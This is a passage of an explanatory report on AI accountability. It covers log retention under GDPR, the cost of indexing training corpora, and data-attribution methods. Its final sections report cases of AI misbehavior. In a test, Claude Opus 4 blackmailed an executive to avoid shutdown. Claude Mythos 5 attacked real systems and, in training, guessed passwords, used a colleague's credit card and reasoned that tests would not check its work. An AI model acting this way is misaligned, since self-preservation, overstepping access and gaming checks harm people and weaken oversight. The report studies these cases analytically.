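The case for deleting such data early rests on two principles in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Data minimization means collecting only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. Storage limitation means keeping it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. Privacy advocates argue that a provider's good intentions can't fully protect the logs it keeps, because thieves can steal them, employees can misuse them, and courts can demand them. A court can also override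 a promise to delete, as in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further and says that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. That is too strong, because the GDPR protects personal data rather than trade secrets and contains no general ban on 30-day logs. It also recognizes that network security can be a legitimate reason to process personal data. Keeping records for a month may be justified if detecting a slow attack requires it, but the provider has to justify it. The provider should also consider whether a week would be enough, or whether it could keep a summary of each request instead of the full text.

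This principle also counts against customer-held logs. EFS protects a hospital's data from Anthropic's employees, but the patients' details are still in a log that someone could steal, so ZDR is better for the patients. If the hospital would otherwise have kept no copy, EFS has created a new record of those details.

Deleting logs early removes evidence of what models did. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching saved transcripts. Those transcripts came from tests, and developers can keep test records for years with little effect on anyone's privacy. Oversight and privacy conflict much more when the logs contain customers' conversations.

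### Counting attacks and leaks

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on numbers that the companies could publish. Anthropic describes attacks spread over many requests in its posts, but doesn't give the number that came through accounts that would otherwise have had ZDR. The June rule looks reasonable if dozens did, but if only one or two did, Anthropic asked a lot of its customers for a small gain in safety.

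How long to keep logs also depends on how long attacks last. Anthropic could take the serious cases it has already caught and work out how many it would have missed with one, seven, or 30 days of logs. If it would have caught nearly all of them with seven days, keeping logs for another three weeks is hard to justify. Anthropic could also use these cases to check whether short summaries of requests would have been enough or whether investigators needed the original text.

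The usefulness of customer-held logs depends on how customers respond to alerts. A bank's security team will probably act on an alert about a stolen password, but a customer who is the attacker will not. A criminal may also spread an attack across several companies' accounts so that no single log looks suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic could test both situations with staged attacks.

On the other side, someone would have to count how often retained logs leak or reach people who shouldn't see them. Companies have little reason to volunteer these figures. It would be reasonable to require a provider that wants to keep millions of conversations for a month to report every unauthorized access to them.

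## Whether a corpus of trillions of words can be searched at a bearable cost

The crudest way to look for an exam question in a training corpus is to read the whole corpus. At a gigabyte per second, a machine would need about 23 hours to read 83 terabytes, the amount of text in the largest public search tool, and it would have to start again for the next question. An index avoids this repeated reading.

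Researchers have indexed training data with suffix arrays, FM-indexes and inverted indexes. These structures differ a lot in how much disk space they need and what they can find.

### Suffix arrays

The search engine infini-gram, which *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* describes, uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The text "to be or not to be" has a suffix starting at each of its six words, plus a seventh that holds only a marker for the end of the text. Here they are in alphabetical order, with the marker sorting before all the words:

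| Row | Starts at word | Suffix | Word just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | END | be |
| 2 | 6 | be END | to |
| 3 | 2 | be or not to be END | to |
| 4 | 4 | not to be END | or |
| 5 | 3 | or not to be END | be |
| 6 | 5 | to be END | not |
| 7 | 1 | to be or not to be END | END |

The suffix array is only the second column: 7, 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. The program doesn't need to store the suffixes, because it can go to any of these positions in the text and read on from there.

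Suppose someone searches for "to be". All the suffixes that begin with this phrase are next to each other, so the program can use binary search. It starts in the middle, at row 4, and finds "not". Since "to" comes later in the alphabet, it can ignore rows 1 to 4. The middle of the remaining rows is row 6, which matches. Row 5 doesn't match and row 7 does, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1.

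Each step of the search halves the number of entries left, so a list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps (2<sup>40</sup> is about 1.1 trillion), and doubling the corpus adds one more. On RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is.

The drawback of infini-gram's index is the disk space it takes. Each token is stored as a two-byte number and each entry in the suffix array as a five-byte number, so infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* tells users to allow 7 bytes per token, plus room for temporary files. Indexing RedPajama took about 10 terabytes and two days on one machine with 128 processors. The tokens also have to fit in memory during the build, so for a larger corpus the developer splits the text into shards, indexes each separately and adds up the counts.

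It is possible to search everything that a large language model trained on. The *API Endpoint* page of infini-gram, a public search service, lists an index of 4.6 trillion tokens for the chat version of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B. The service had handled more than 800 million queries by October 2025.

Searchers can also ask for documents in which two phrases occur near each other, but the counts can be inaccurate if a phrase is very common, because infini-gram then checks only a sample of its occurrences. In an example from infini-gram's *Python Package*, a search for "this" near "that" in a small part of the Pile gives 982,128 matches with the default settings, while an exact count gives 480,107. The software marks the larger number as approximate, but an auditor who overlooked the mark would report about twice as many matches as there are.

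### The FM-index

The same team built infini-gram mini to save space. It uses an FM-index, a structure that biologists have long used to search DNA. The program stores the last column of the table in place of the original text. This column lists the word just before each suffix: be, to, to, or, be, not, END. Although the words are out of order, the program can search the column and even rebuild the text from it.

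It searches backwards, so to find "not to be" it starts with "be", which begins rows 2 and 3. The last column has "to" in both rows, so "to be" occurs twice. It then finds the rows that begin with those two "to"s. A word's occurrences are in the same order in the last column as among the sorted suffixes, because both are ordered by the text that follows the word. Five entries sort before "to" (END, be, be, not, or), so the first "to" in the last column belongs to row 6 and the second to row 7. The last column has "not" in row 6 and the end marker in row 7, so "not to be" occurs once.

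infini-gram mini does this with single bytes, which are mostly letters, where the example uses words. It saves space by giving common characters short codes and by keeping only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. If it needs a missing entry, it steps back through the text one character at a time until it reaches an entry that it did keep, then adds the number of steps. The finished index is 44% as large as the text. With almost no stored entries it could shrink to 26%, but searches would take longer.

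Infini-gram mini is slower than infini-gram because its smaller index needs several disk reads for every character. Counting a 100-character string in the Pile takes infini-gram 13 milliseconds and infini-gram mini 696. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 17 terabytes, counting a 200-character string takes infini-gram mini 5.7 seconds. At that rate, an examiner could get counts for 500 questions of that length in less than an hour.

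Her bigger problem is that the match has to be exact. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* notes that even capital letters matter, so a copy of her question with one changed comma would not turn up. She could search for shorter pieces of each question, but that would take more queries and return more accidental matches.

The team indexed all 83 terabytes, which include the Pile and DCLM-baseline, in 99 days of computing on a single machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 tebibytes of memory. The corpus is split into 137 shards, so 137 such machines could have finished in 19 hours. Indexing this much text was feasible only because the team had rewritten the existing software to use many processors at once, which made it 18 times faster on a test file.

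Others can now use the software without repeating that work. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes a public index of 1.36 billion news articles built with infini-gram mini.

### Inverted indexes

Elasticsearch, a search engine that many companies run on their own documents, uses an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists where each word occurs, giving the documents and the positions within them. In the text "to be or not to be", "to" is at positions 1 and 5 and "be" is at 2 and 6. To find the phrase "to be", the program compares the two lists and keeps the places where "be" comes directly after "to".

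An inverted index allows looser matching than the other two. Before listing the words, the software can convert capitals to lower case, remove accents and cut off endings, so that "change" also finds "Changes". The searcher can also allow gaps between words. In the set-up that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used for Apertus, a search for "climate change" with a gap of two words also finds "climate action and change".

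This cleaning can remove too much. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an earlier pipeline for FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. The pipeline drops common English words from the main version of each text. Every word in Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" is on the usual list of such words, so a search of that version couldn't find the line. The pipeline also stores a more exact version, where a search could find it, but that version takes up more space.

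The FineWeb-2 team indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. Most searches took milliseconds, and all took less than two seconds. Build times depended heavily on the settings. The German text, split into 16 shards, took about eight hours to index. The French text was smaller but took almost twice as long because the team had split it into only seven shards, each larger than Elasticsearch recommends.

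For Apertus, the index was between 1.1 and 2.8 times the size of the text, depending on the dataset. Elasticsearch processed about 10,300 English documents per second, but only 589 per second in the main set of other European languages. Part of this difference arose because the team was also removing duplicates from the European set. Without that step, Elasticsearch processed a small set at 1,933 documents per second, about a fifth of the English speed.

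All the work on Apertus took 7,741 node-hours, where a node is one machine in the supercomputer. The builds for the separate datasets took about 755 hours in total, so if each build ran on one node, most of the node-hours went on trials, tuning and searches. The next team should need far fewer. The work used 4.3 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs well under $1,000 in most countries.

An examiner who found her question in the Apertus index would learn a lot, but if she didn't find it, the question could still be in the 43% of training tokens that the index leaves out. The method doesn't prevent the team from indexing the rest.

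### Searching by meaning

None of these indexes would find the examiner's question if someone had translated or thoroughly reworded it. The developer could use embeddings to find such versions. A small language model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program does the same with the search text and looks for the closest vectors.

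Searching by meaning costs more than matching exact text because a model has to read the whole corpus to turn it into vectors. Comparing a query with billions of vectors one by one is slow, so most systems use shortcuts that miss some of the closest passages. A developer that finds nothing this way can't be sure that nothing is there. Similarity also has no natural cutoff, so somebody has to choose a threshold and read the passages that meet it.

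*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) proposes a compromise that needs less computation and also works on trillions of tokens. The method assigns vectors to single words, replaces words in the query with others of similar meaning, and looks up the resulting phrases in a suffix array. This should find a question even if someone has replaced a few of its words. Because the method keeps the word order, it would probably miss a complete rewrite.

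### The twelvefold saving

*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* says that infini-gram mini needs 12 times less storage than the original infini-gram. The University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2026), puts the new index at 7% of the old one's size, which would be a 14-fold saving. The published sizes of the indexes don't support either number.

Both systems have indexed the same 2.9 billion documents from DCLM-baseline. The infini-gram index takes 33 tebibytes (about 36 terabytes), a little under five times the 7.5 terabytes of the infini-gram mini index. The ratio for the Pile is almost the same. The infini-gram total may include web addresses and other details that the infini-gram mini total leaves out, in which case the real ratio for DCLM is closer to four.

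The larger claims seem to come from a comparison with a suffix array that has an entry for every byte of the text. For each byte, such an index stores a five-byte entry and the byte itself, so it is six times as large as the text. An index 0.44 times as large as the text is about 7% of that size. But infini-gram has only one entry per token, and tokens in DCLM average 3.8 bytes.

A smaller index also costs less to store. According to the Allen School, storing an index of the whole internet with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month. Common Crawl holds about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of text. If the estimate assumes an index six times that size, it implies a price of about $80 per terabyte per month, roughly what Amazon charges for ordinary solid-state storage. At that price, storing an index of Common Crawl would cost about $150,000 a month with the original infini-gram and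 about $35,000 with infini-gram mini.

### The bill for a leading developer

According to the thesis, the expense of building an index is mainly computing time, and the expense of running it is mainly storage. Amazon has charged about $13 an hour for a machine like the one that built infini-gram mini's index. At a cautious $15 an hour, the 99 days (2,371 node-hours) would cost about $36,000. Using 137 machines at once would cost only slightly more, because cloud companies charge for each machine by the hour. Storage for the 37-terabyte index would add about $3,000 a month.

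Leading developers don't publish the size of their corpora. OpenAI disclosed only that GPT-6 Astra's text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. Suppose such a model's corpus has 100 trillion tokens, which is a guess and probably high. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 400 terabytes of text. infini-gram mini takes about 1.2 days to index a terabyte on one machine, so indexing the whole corpus would take about 480 machine-days, or 11,520 node-hours.

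The other estimates in the table use the same prices. The infini-gram estimate is scaled up from RedPajama. The Elasticsearch estimate is scaled up from the 755 hours for Apertus and is the least certain, because a rented machine may be slower or faster than a supercomputer node. For embeddings, the developer cuts the text into 200 billion passages of 500 tokens and stores about 2 kilobytes for each. A model with 300 million parameters needs about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations to read 100 trillion tokens. That takes roughly 56,000 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) that performs 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

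| Index for 100 trillion tokens | Computing time | Cost to build | Index size | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 3,500 node-hours | $52,000 | 700 TB | $56,000 |
| infini-gram mini | 11,500 node-hours | $173,000 | 176 TB | $14,000 |
| Elasticsearch | 18,000 node-hours | $270,000 | 550 TB | $44,000 |
| Embeddings, small model | 56,000 GPU-hours | $167,000 | 410 TB | $33,000 |

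infini-gram is cheaper to build than infini-gram mini but more expensive to keep, and the totals cross after about three months. A developer that needs an index for a two-week investigation should therefore choose the larger one. For embeddings, the choice of model matters most. One with 8 billion parameters would raise the cost of the build from $167,000 to about $4.5 million.

Even so, these are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. If a training run cost $500 million, infini-gram mini would add less than 0.1% to it in the first year, storage included. If the corpus is ten times larger than guessed, it would still add less than 1%. Small developers have small corpora, so they would pay less. Indexing the 8-terabyte Common Pile would cost about $3,500.

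The estimates leave out engineers' pay, which could easily exceed the cost of the machines. The thesis lists the problems that arose as infini-gram grew. The borrowed code could handle only 4 billion documents, heavy traffic filled the server's memory and crashed it, and the operating system couldn't address more than 128 tebibytes of index files in the usual way, a limit that the index in the example above would exceed. But the team solved these problems and published its code, and a leading developer has many more engineers than a university group.

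A developer can also give an auditor access to the index at little cost by running a query service on its own machines, which takes little memory or processing power. This avoids the expense of copying the index. Infini-gram gives Amazon's transfer fee as $0.09 per gigabyte, so moving all 176 terabytes would cost almost $16,000.

### Images, RL data, updates and deletion

All of this is about text. An index of captions and transcripts covers what people wrote or said about an image or video, but not what it shows. Developers can find copies of a known picture with little computation by comparing digital fingerprints. Finding every picture of a certain kind requires embeddings, with the same uncertainty as for text. Sampling a million hours of video at one frame per second produces 3.6 billion vectors, which is manageable. But the developer has to decode all the video first, and anything that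 appears for half a second may fall between two sampled frames.

RL data is harder to search. The developer can index the transcripts like any other text, which is enough to find a particular command or web address, but finding a kind of conduct takes a classifier like those METR proposed, which has to read all the transcripts. Reading a trillion tokens would cost $100,000 with a cheap model at 10 cents per million tokens, and $3 million with a stronger one at $3 per million. Once an index exists, another search costs almost nothing, but a classifier has to read everything again for each new question. It therefore makes sense to ask several questions at once, or to use the cheap model to choose what the stronger one reads.

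Adding new data is easy with all these systems. A developer can index each new batch as another shard and leave the old ones alone.

Removing data is harder, because neither infini-gram nor infini-gram mini is designed to cut a single document out of a finished shard, so the developer would have to rebuild the whole shard. Rebuilding a 700-gigabyte shard for infini-gram mini takes 12 to 19 hours and costs up to $285. That is affordable for one request, but the 400-terabyte corpus would have about 570 shards, and a thousand requests scattered at random would affect more than 80% of them. Rebuilding those would cost about $140,000, so a developer with many requests would want to process them in batches, perhaps a few times a year.

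A developer could hide the documents from search results in the meantime, but even after deleting them from its corpus it would still have a copy in the index. An FM-index contains the whole text in compressed form, and anyone who has the files can reconstruct it. Elasticsearch is better suited to frequent deletions because it can mark single documents as deleted and remove them later during routine maintenance. For a developer with strict deletion duties, this may be worth the larger index.

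Cost is a good reason not to run a strong model over every RL transcript each time somebody has a question, but it is a poor reason for a leading developer not to index its training text. Some developers may already have done part of the indexing. The infini-gram code for building suffix arrays comes from a program that researchers wrote to remove duplicates from training data, so a company that removes duplicates this way already builds most of an index and then discards it.

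## Whether a match in the training data explains an output

With an index, a developer can find a model's words in its training data within seconds. It takes much more work to find out whether the model wrote those words because of the documents that contain them, and nobody can yet do this reliably for the largest models.

### Matching an answer to its corpus

Ai2's OLMoTrace was the first system to search a full corpus of trillions of tokens for the words of an answer while the user waits. For OLMo 2 32B, it covers 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

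1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word, and the program drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure how unusual a stretch is, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in it.
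3. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten passages from the training data, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt plus the model's answer.

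The second step favors rare words as well as long stretches. If five tokens each make up 1% of all text, the product of their frequencies is 10<sup>−10</sup>. If three tokens each occur once in 100,000, the product is 10<sup>−15</sup>, so the program would keep the shorter phrase first.

An answer of 458 tokens contains more than 100,000 stretches of text, but OLMoTrace doesn't have to look them all up. It searches the suffix array once from each starting point in the answer. The array is sorted, so even if the rest of the answer isn't in the corpus, it would belong next to the entry that shares the longest opening with it. In a test on 98 conversations with answers of about that length, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

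One person then rated the documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document scored 1.90 on average and the top five scored 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.73), so the team used GPT-4o to tune the system. With the final settings, its ratings averaged 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five. These scores are decent for a search tool, but they measure only relevance, and a document can be relevant to an answer without having affected it.

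Liu and colleagues describe a case in which OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, was in its post-training data word for word. But a model that had really learned combinatorics would probably write the same line, because there is one right answer and a standard way to write it. The team warns users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that it is true.

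Longer matches are much better evidence. If a model reproduces 200 words of a novel, the match can't be a coincidence, so the model must have learned the passage from some copy. If there are several copies, the investigator still can't tell which one.

### Removing the text and training again

An investigator would like to know what the model would have done without the document. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the gold standard for data attribution as removing the example from the training set, training again, and seeing what changes. Testing every example this way would take one training run each, which is impossible with billions of documents.

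If Paris appears as the capital of France on a thousand pages in the training data, removing any one of them will not change the model's answer, although the model learned the fact from all of them together. To test their influence, the investigator has to remove them as a group, and so needs to know which pages belong in it.

Two models trained on the same data will differ somewhat if they start from different random weights or read the data in a different order. A single model retrained without the matching text may therefore differ from the original for reasons unrelated to that text. To account for this, the investigator can average over several retraining runs, or retrain with the same random choices as the original run.

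Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the effect of removing training text on small GPT-2-type models. They trained one on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two halves, such as a city and its country, occurred together at least ten times. The model had learned 20.5% of them, or about 660. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that contained both halves of a learned fact, along with many that contained only one half, and trained again.

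The new model lost only 261 of those facts. For about 400 others, a search of the original corpus would have found many sentences linking the two halves, but the model answered correctly without them. Some of these answers were probably guesses, because the test was multiple choice. The filter will also have missed sentences that used unfamiliar names, and the model could have inferred some answers from related text. Still, this result is a good reason not to assume that a model knows a fact because of the sentences that state it.

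Removing sentences from the training data had a much clearer effect on grammar. When the team removed those with words like "himself" and "herself", a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens could no longer reliably choose between "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself".

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. In the form that Sindlinger and colleagues give, the influence of a training example *z* on a query *q* is:

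influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. A language model has a low loss on a text if it gave high probabilities to the words that actually came next. The other terms are:

- ∇L(*z*), the gradient of the loss on the training example. It is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how quickly the loss on *z* would rise if that weight increased.
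- ∇L(*q*), the same list for the query. The T means that the formula multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- H, the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the model's final weights. Its inverse, H<sup>−1</sup>, converts the pull of one example into a movement of the weights. If the loss curves sharply, the rest of the data holds the weights in place and removing one example hardly moves them.

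Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the loss on *q* if the developer removed *z*. A positive result means *z* was helping to lower that loss.

Suppose a model predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by its only weight, *w*. Its training data are three rides: 1 km for $1, 1 km for $3, and 2 km for $4. The loss is the squared error, and the best fit is *w* = 2, or $2 per kilometer. The query is a 2 km ride that cost $3. The model predicts $4, so its loss is 1.

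For a ride of *x* km that cost *y* dollars, the gradient is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), which is 4 for the query. H is the average of 2*x*<sup>2</sup> over the three training rides, which is also 4. Each ride's influence is therefore 4 × ¼ × its gradient.

| Ride removed | Gradient | Influence | Predicted change in loss | Real change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km for $1 | 2 | 2 | +0.67 | +0.96 |
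| 1 km for $3 | −2 | −2 | −0.67 | −0.64 |
| 2 km for $4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates have the right sign and roughly the right size, although the formula is meant for tiny changes and removing one of three rides is a large one. The 2 km ride, in the last row, resembles the query most closely, so a search for matches would return it first. But removing it has no effect, because the other two rides alone lead to the same price per kilometer.

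Language models don't meet the formula's assumptions nearly as well. The formula assumes training continued until the loss reached a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. In some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards, and then H has no usable inverse. Researchers can adjust H to avoid this, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that with the usual adjustments the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing an example.

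### Approximations, and how well they predict retraining

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which is too many to store or invert. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and replaces the layer's part of the Hessian with two smaller tables, one based on the numbers that enter the layer and the other on the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million. A further correction, the "E" in the name, requires another pass over the training data.

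TRAK instead shortens each gradient from billions of entries to thousands by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. This roughly preserves how closely any two gradients align. TRAK then builds a small substitute for the Hessian from the shortened gradients. The developer can save both and reuse them for every new query.

The gradients still take up a lot of space. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) kept 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, which took up 87 terabytes for a corpus of 160 billion tokens. At the same ratio, a corpus of 100 trillion tokens would need about 54,000 terabytes. Storing that would cost over $4 million a month at $80 per terabyte, compared with about $14,000 for an infini-gram mini text index. Computing the gradients takes roughly as much work as training on the whole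 corpus once.

To test such estimates, researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain, and record how the loss on a query changes. They repeat this with many random parts, then compare the ranking of the real changes with the ranking the method predicted. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ran this test in *MAGIC* by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with 1% of the data removed each time. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance, while the paper's own method, also called MAGIC, scored 0.97.

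MAGIC works backwards through the training run, step by step, and calculates exactly how a slight change in the weight given to each example would have changed the final result. It does this without a Hessian. The calculation assumes the random choices stay the same, so it applies to one particular model rather than to models of that kind in general. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed, because it extrapolates from very small changes.

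The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as the training run, and it has to start again for each query. If a model cost $500 million to train, tracing one output this way would cost between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the computing needed to study many queries by measuring combinations of them and estimating the separate results. The method beat the alternatives at the same budget, but the language model it was tested on had only 92 million parameters. For now, calculations like these are practical for a short fine-tuning stage or a small model.

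### Facts and the documents that teach them

Chang and colleagues used an approach that needs less compute so they could work at a larger scale. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 and looked for the passages behind 5,415 facts. They compared BM25 with TrackStar, their own refinement of TRAK and similar methods.

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. It put at least one in its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. To measure a passage's effect on the model, the team trained the finished model on that passage for one more step and checked how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points for passages retrieved by TrackStar and 0.83 for those retrieved by BM25.

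Some of TrackStar's top results are easy to understand. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The passage doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it could support a guess based on his name. Other results look like noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics.

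One extra training step is an imperfect test of cause, though. If the model learned a fact from a page early in training, another step on that page may have little effect because there is nothing left to learn from it. The experiment shows that TrackStar finds text that would change the finished model, but not that the same text caused the model's existing behavior. Checking that by retraining an 8-billion-parameter model many times would have been too expensive.

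Tracing has also been difficult in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The 500 highest-ranked documents included one that supported the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found one reason for these failures. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents it could have learned them from. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, but when each appeared in 50, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

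Part of the trouble is that the usual loss makes the gradient for a word shrink in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. If the model is 99% sure of the right word, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be with the alternative loss Yu and colleagues propose. The words the model has learned best therefore contribute least, and averaging over a whole document dilutes their contribution further. In one test, when the team changed the loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of right documents that one simple method found rose from 1% to 100%.

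The new loss also helped in a test with real facts, in which researchers retrained models without the highest-ranked documents. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the reduction from 30% to 46%.

This may be compatible with the finding that EK-FAC was no better than chance on Gemma-2B, because Ilyas and Engstrom removed documents at random, while Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked ones. A method could rank some important documents at the top and get the rest of the list badly wrong. It would then be useful for choosing what to read, but not for predicting what would happen if a publisher's books were missing from the corpus. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of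 filtering or reweighting a language model's training data.

In the grammar tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, many of the highest-ranked sentences lacked the construction being tested but contained something related. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might score highly, and it may well have helped the model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts, no more than 35% of the top ten sentences contained both halves of the fact. An investigator can use a high score as a reason to read a document, but can't rule a document out just because it scored low, especially if the corpus contains many others like it.

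### Blackmail and stories about evil AI

Tracing a fact is easier than tracing misbehavior, because the investigator knows what a document stating the fact would look like. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where the model read emails saying that it would be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic said in May 2026 that "the original source of the behaviour" was internet writing in which AIs are evil and want to preserve themselves.

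In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident. The behavior might have spread from other post-training, such as training for capabilities. Or safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and included very little work with tools, might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave.

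They chose the last explanation for several reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was drawing on a more general idea of an AI. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, stories and documents about Claude's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if post-training was rewarding misbehavior.

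This is good evidence that the company found a remedy, but weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail. Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, just as a driving course can help people who never learned bad habits from films. Behavior could also improve overall during reinforcement learning even if a smaller part of that training made it worse. Kutasov and colleagues list reasons for their explanation, but these don't include results from a model trained without the suspected text.

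*Alignment Pretraining* ran that kind of experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters. It reports that filtering out most text about AI, along with text about other menacing non-human minds, reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on questions from a different set of sources. So internet text about AI can make a model behave worse, as Anthropic suspected.

But the filter removed text about AI in general, including news and research, so the result can't be attributed specifically to stories of evil machines. The filtered model still made the bad choice almost a third of the time, presumably for other reasons. After all the models had gone through the same post-training, the one given extra text about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on ordinary data. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.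 If that is right, such text could make a finished product like Claude behave better or worse.

Choosing one of two answers is also different from carrying out blackmail with an email account. On this evidence, an investigator could say that internet text about AI probably contributed to the blackmail and that Anthropic's safety training failed to correct it. Calling that text "the original source" is too strong, and it moves attention from the company's training to other people's writing, although Kutasov and colleagues clearly state that the safety training had a gap.

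### Biased reasoning in reinforcement learning

Anthropic's next attempt began after Claude Mythos 5 attacked systems on the open internet during a security test while insisting in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic published its inquiry in September 2026 and called this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The company used language models to search records of reinforcement learning for similar reasoning, much as METR has proposed. They flagged an episode (one attempt at a task) if Mythos 5 recognized a rule and then argued its way around it. They flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late. In about 42% of the flagged episodes, Mythos 5 had reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. None of the cases was nearly as severe as the incident.

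Anthropic took the lack of any increase as a sign that training wasn't directly encouraging the behavior. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an indirect effect. Episodes that reward a model for one kind of cheating could make it more willing to deceive itself elsewhere, and a classifier looking for biased reasoning would not flag those episodes. The training rates also explain little about how models behave in tests. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both had rates of around 2.5%, but Opus 4.6 showed far more biased reasoning when tested.

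A narrower search, which looked more promising, found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the website or application was simulated. Most came from a small group of computer-use tasks whose faults made the intended solution impossible. For instance, Mythos 5 guessed large numbers of passwords, and in one task it paid with a colleague's credit card, saying it was in "a sandbox anyway".

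The training episodes strikingly resemble the incident, but that does not establish that they caused it. In training, the model was right that the websites were simulated, and the behavior became less common as training went on. In one group of tasks, the rate late in training was 0.14% for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5, a newer model that did much better in tests of biased reasoning. If these episodes were the main cause, Opus 5 should have done worse on those tests than Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

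A comparison of two training runs was more informative. Both started from the same saved copy of the model, halfway through reinforcement learning. One became the released Mythos 5, and the other included more environments that teach a model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that reward it for admitting failure. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 for the shared starting point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the run with the extra environments.

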